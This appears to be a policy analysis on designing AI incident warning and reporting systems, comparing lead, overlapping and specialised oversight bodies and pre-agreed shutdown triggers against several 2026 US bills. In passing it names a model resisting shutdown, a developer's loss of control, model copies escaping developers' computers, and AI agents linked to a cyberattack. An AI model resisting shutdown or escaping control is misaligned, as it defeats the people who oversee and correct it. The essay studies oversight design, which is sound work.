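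One argument for a single organization is that it would have more authority. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental treaties have no central organization, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries for decades to use gases that warm the climate. A single organization would also need only one set of machine-learning experts, who are in short supply.

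But governments are slow to create international organizations. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A single organization also gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure, although powerful interests can afford to send people to every meeting of a fragmented system. And a badly designed central body could block better ones, an outcome Cihon and colleagues considered worse than fragmentation.

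They also reasoned that a decentralized system fails only if all its parts fail at the same time. This argument is similar to Landau's and has the same weakness. AI evaluators that depend on the same developers for evidence could easily fail together.

Cihon and colleagues left the choice open and proposed monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, the evidence on gaps is discouraging. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that laws and databases define an AI incident in different ways, and that no widely used system collects near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the European Union, Britain, Japan and others, but not the United States or China. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions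 it found on assessing AI risks require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

### Four designs

The table gives one design for each view of warning. The designs are inferences from what each side argues. Nobody has published them in this form, though several bills in Congress come close to parts of them.

| Design | Who receives reports | Who assesses them | Who may publish | Who answers for a miss |
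|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead body | The lead body | Its own analysts | Its director | Its director |
| Overlapping bodies | Every body, directly from developers | Each body separately | Each body, without permission | Each body, for its own assessment |
| A few different bodies | The body in charge of that kind of evidence | That body, while another spot-checks its work | Each body, on its own subject | The official named for that duty |
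| Responses agreed beforehand | The people who can stop a model | Duty officers, using written triggers | Whoever orders the stop | Whoever wrote the triggers or ignored them |

Supporters of a single lead body would require every developer to report to it and let it search their records. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill with a reporting requirement of this kind, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to report dangerous incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These incidents would include a model resisting shutdown, even if it harmed nobody. Commerce would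 have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine a new model for 30 days before release, and the agency could extend this by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill goes well beyond warning, because the agency that judged the danger would also have a large say in whether the company could sell the model.

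Similar ideas came earlier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained in 2024 that Britain's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for compulsory incident reporting after AI systems are released, because it considers advanced AI as critical to national security as civilian nuclear power or aviation.

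Defenders of overlap would give several bodies their own legal right of access, separate funding and the right to publish. Most of these bodies already exist, but under this design developers could no longer decide what each one sees. Some of the best evidence for it comes from a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, cited by Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Most reports reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through one main system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff made a useful but fairly small contribution, supplying 7 percent of all reports and adding information to another 7 percent that somebody else had already filed.

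*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments should support independent incident databases, partly to check what companies report. Wei and Heim are less hopeful about existing databases, which often lack the details needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, could reduce overlap. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. But it would also move the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to a sponsor's office quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Having several verifiers could make up for some of the lost overlap in judging evidence, but it could not replace a state's freedom to demand evidence when the federal government will not.

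Critics of redundancy would ask what each additional body can see that the others cannot. Three might be enough: one to inspect developers' records, one to run its own secret tests on models, and one to collect reports from users and victims. A named official would lead each body, so that nobody could assume the job belonged to someone else. The third body could be more valuable than it sounds, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

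Senator Edward Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations partly follows this design. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, its five members could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings, but they would not regulate anyone. AI companies now mostly investigate their own breaches, which critics see as a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. No other American body currently has the job the board would do, though it would act mainly after damage had occurred.

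People who share Betts's view would assume that each of these bodies will eventually miss something. Wei and Heim make a similar point about AI, citing the theory that severe accidents are inevitable in complex systems. On this view, money would be best spent on deciding in advance who can stop a model and on what evidence, rehearsing the procedure, and making sure that hospitals and power companies can work without AI for a while.

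The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, covers part of this. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their models, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ignoring an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The department would still have to decide during the emergency whether the danger was real.

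*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling more of that question beforehand. It lists three events that should bring an immediate international response even if no harm has been confirmed: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. It cites as precedent the WHO rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. The Future Society (2026) reports that a meeting in Athens held closed sessions on similar "red lines" and on preparing for serious incidents.

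### The designs in four situations

Nobody has tested these designs, so the verdicts in the next table are inferences from the earlier arguments and cases.

| Situation | One lead body | Overlapping bodies | A few different bodies | Agreed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clues at three developers | Good, if it can search records | Good only if each sees all three developers | Good, if one body covers all developers' records | Fair, at the price of many false alarms |
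| Blind spot in a test everyone uses | Poor | Poor, unless the bodies choose other tests | Good | Fair, if the triggers do not depend on the test |
| Government wants a warning suppressed | Poor | Good | Good, if one body is beyond its reach | Fair |
| Danger develops in days | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

**Scattered clues.** Suppose three developers each notice something slightly odd about models trained by the same new method. In the earlier calculation, the chance of danger was about 5 percent given one clue and 56 percent given all three. A lead body could combine the clues only if it received them. If the law required developers to report any danger they thought at least 10 percent likely, each would lawfully stay silent at 5 percent, and the lead body would receive nothing. It would need either reports of much weaker signs or the power to search for them itself.

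Present laws have a related fault. According to Gomez and colleagues, incidents are mostly assessed one at a time under both California's law and the EU's AI Act. By contrast, EU financial rules require banks and other financial firms to count computer incidents together if they share a root cause. When Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten cases, a wave of deepfake images met the criteria only because the images could be counted together.

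Developers could also share clues with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Exactly how they use the agreement is unclear, and rivals have commercial reasons to say little.

Agreed responses can make up for some of the failure to pool clues. Suppose holding back a model for three days costs $150 million and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1.5 percent, so one clue would be enough to justify it. But about nineteen of every twenty such pauses would prove unnecessary, and developers would soon press for a looser rule.

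**A shared blind spot.** Suppose every evaluator measures hacking ability with the same set of problems, and a new model has a dangerous skill that none of those problems requires. A lead body would get a reassuring score, and so would each of three overlapping bodies. The critic's design does best in this case because it includes a body whose purpose is to test differently. A lead body could order a second test, but someone would first have to suspect that the usual one was inadequate.

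The law seldom requires anyone to look for warning signs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation let the organization assess itself, while only 30 allow for an independent evaluator. Most of the provisions do not define a passing result. Responses agreed in advance can fail for the same reasons if they are triggered by a test score. A trigger based on what a model does, such as entering a system without permission, would still work.

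**Suppression.** A government proud of its AI industry could learn, shortly before an election, that its leading company has lost control of a model. It could easily silence a single warning body, but not several with different funders, as the famine monitors showed. A foreign institute would help most, but only if it had its own access to the evidence, which the government could cut off by classifying it. Giving the work to an agency like the NSA would make suppression easier, since much of what it learns is secret from the start.

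Agreed responses give less protection than they may appear to. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but the department's secretary serves the president and could decline to. Moran's rule about notifying Congress might help more. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president after the November 2026 elections. Congressional leaders would then include people with strong reasons to publicize a warning that the White House disliked, and perhaps to exaggerate it.

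**A danger that develops in days.** On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Under Moran's bill, its report would have been due on 27 July, two weeks after the main attack ended, and Congress might have heard on 29 July. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have helped before OpenAI knew what was happening.

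A single lead body can decide quickly because it doesn't have to consult anyone. With several overlapping bodies, at least one is more likely to notice the danger, but they may lose time disagreeing. Neither advantage matters as much as having someone on duty with the authority to stop the model at once. If the number of computers under attack doubled every day, it would be 128 times higher if the shutdown came after nine days instead of two. Even a prompt shutdown would not stop copies that have already left the developer's computers.

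### Combining the designs

A government could combine rows of the first table by collecting evidence in one place and having several bodies judge it. Developers would send each report once, through a portal that copied it to three assessors at the same time. The assessors would write down their conclusions before seeing one another's. One lead body would speak to the public, but any assessor could publish a disagreement beside the lead body's statement. This combination is also an inference, although parts of it have precedents.

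American aviation separates the organization that receives reports from the one that punishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how pilots and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which collects the reports for the FAA. Wei and Heim explain that people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so a system meant for learning usually has to be separate from one meant for holding companies to account.

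Hoefer sees the same problem in AI, where a candid report could help a company's opponents in court as much as it helps people prevent the next incident. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to share near misses as well as incidents, and defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. Few companies will describe such events frankly if the description can be used to sue them. Markey's bill would let people report near misses anonymously, though it covers only those in cybersecurity.

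Wei and Heim also mention a "federated" system, an idea they take from *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Government, industry and non-profit organizations would keep their own reporting systems but use a common standard. That would spare a company from describing one incident in four ways for four authorities, but it would not ensure that anyone combined the reports.

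Combining the designs requires more resources than a single lead body, mostly more experts. Suppose a body needs 20 specialists to examine developers' records and 10 to judge what they find. One lead body needs 30 people, and three complete bodies need 90. Three assessment teams that share one team of record examiners need 50. If the country has only 60 such people, it can staff the shared design but not three complete bodies. However, all three assessment teams will miss whatever the shared examiners overlook. The assessors could reduce that risk by searching a random sample of the records themselves.

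Secrecy is harder to arrange. Reports may describe ways to break into a model or get it to help build a weapon. If each assessor has a 2 percent chance of leaking such material in a year, the chance that at least one of three independent assessors leaks it is about 6 percent. To reduce this risk, assessors could read the most dangerous material at one guarded site without taking copies. But then whoever controls the site or grants security clearances could shut out an assessor they found troublesome.

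Getting several opinions also takes time. To reduce the delay, the government could require less agreement for steps that are easy to undo. An alarm from any one assessor might pause a model for a day, while a longer ban or a public warning would need alarms from two. That rule would still be too slow for an attack that spread in minutes, which the developer's own staff would have to stop.

### What Congress could build by accident

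If Congress passed all of these bills, Commerce would receive reports, the NSA would examine new models and Homeland Security could order shutdowns. This would mostly divide the labour among the agencies and add little redundancy. Nothing in the descriptions of these bills would have Commerce check the NSA's work if the NSA misjudged a model.

The boards are the exception. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would do much the same work as Markey's board, but it would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, while Markey's would be independent. Congress is unlikely to pay for both, and Markey's board would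 clearly be less vulnerable to suppression.

Congress's structure partly explains this patchwork. The first draft of one large AI package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena. To protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a special panel on AI, as Lau and colleagues report. Any of these bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Members of the new Congress could then decide how the bills fit together, but only if someone is responsible for looking at all of them.

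### How a shared portal could become a gatekeeper

A portal that automatically copies every report to the assessors is a coordinator, but it could become a gatekeeper without anyone planning it. The staff might begin by removing duplicates, then reports that seem trivial, and then reports that a developer has asked them to hold until its lawyers have reviewed them. The assessors would then be like monitors behind a single gatekeeper, unable to catch any danger whose report the portal held back. They would probably not notice, since they would never see the missing reports.

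An investigating board's voting rules can make it a gatekeeper. The ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority vote of the board to open an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The rule would keep a small staff from wasting time on minor cases, but it would also let a majority decline to investigate an embarrassing one. The bill would require the board to publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would at least make such a refusal easier to challenge. Letting any two members open a preliminary inquiry would be safer, though it would lead to some wasted work.

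The lead body's summary can also leave out dissent, as the public version of the Iraq estimate largely did. An assessor's right to publish does little good if the minister reads only the first page, so the law could require that page to include any disagreement in the dissenter's own words. Like the head of the American warning staff in 1975, AI assessors could also have the right to write directly to the president, but at any time, not only when a danger already looks urgent.

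Outsiders need a way to tell whether the portal is still passing reports on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries' reporting systems partly on whether they have published official records of handling specific AI incidents, but a country could meet that standard by publishing a single case. It would be much more informative to publish monthly figures for how many reports developers sent, how many reached every assessor and how long they took. When Canada's disease alerts fell from dozens a year to one, a published count would have let their readers ask why.
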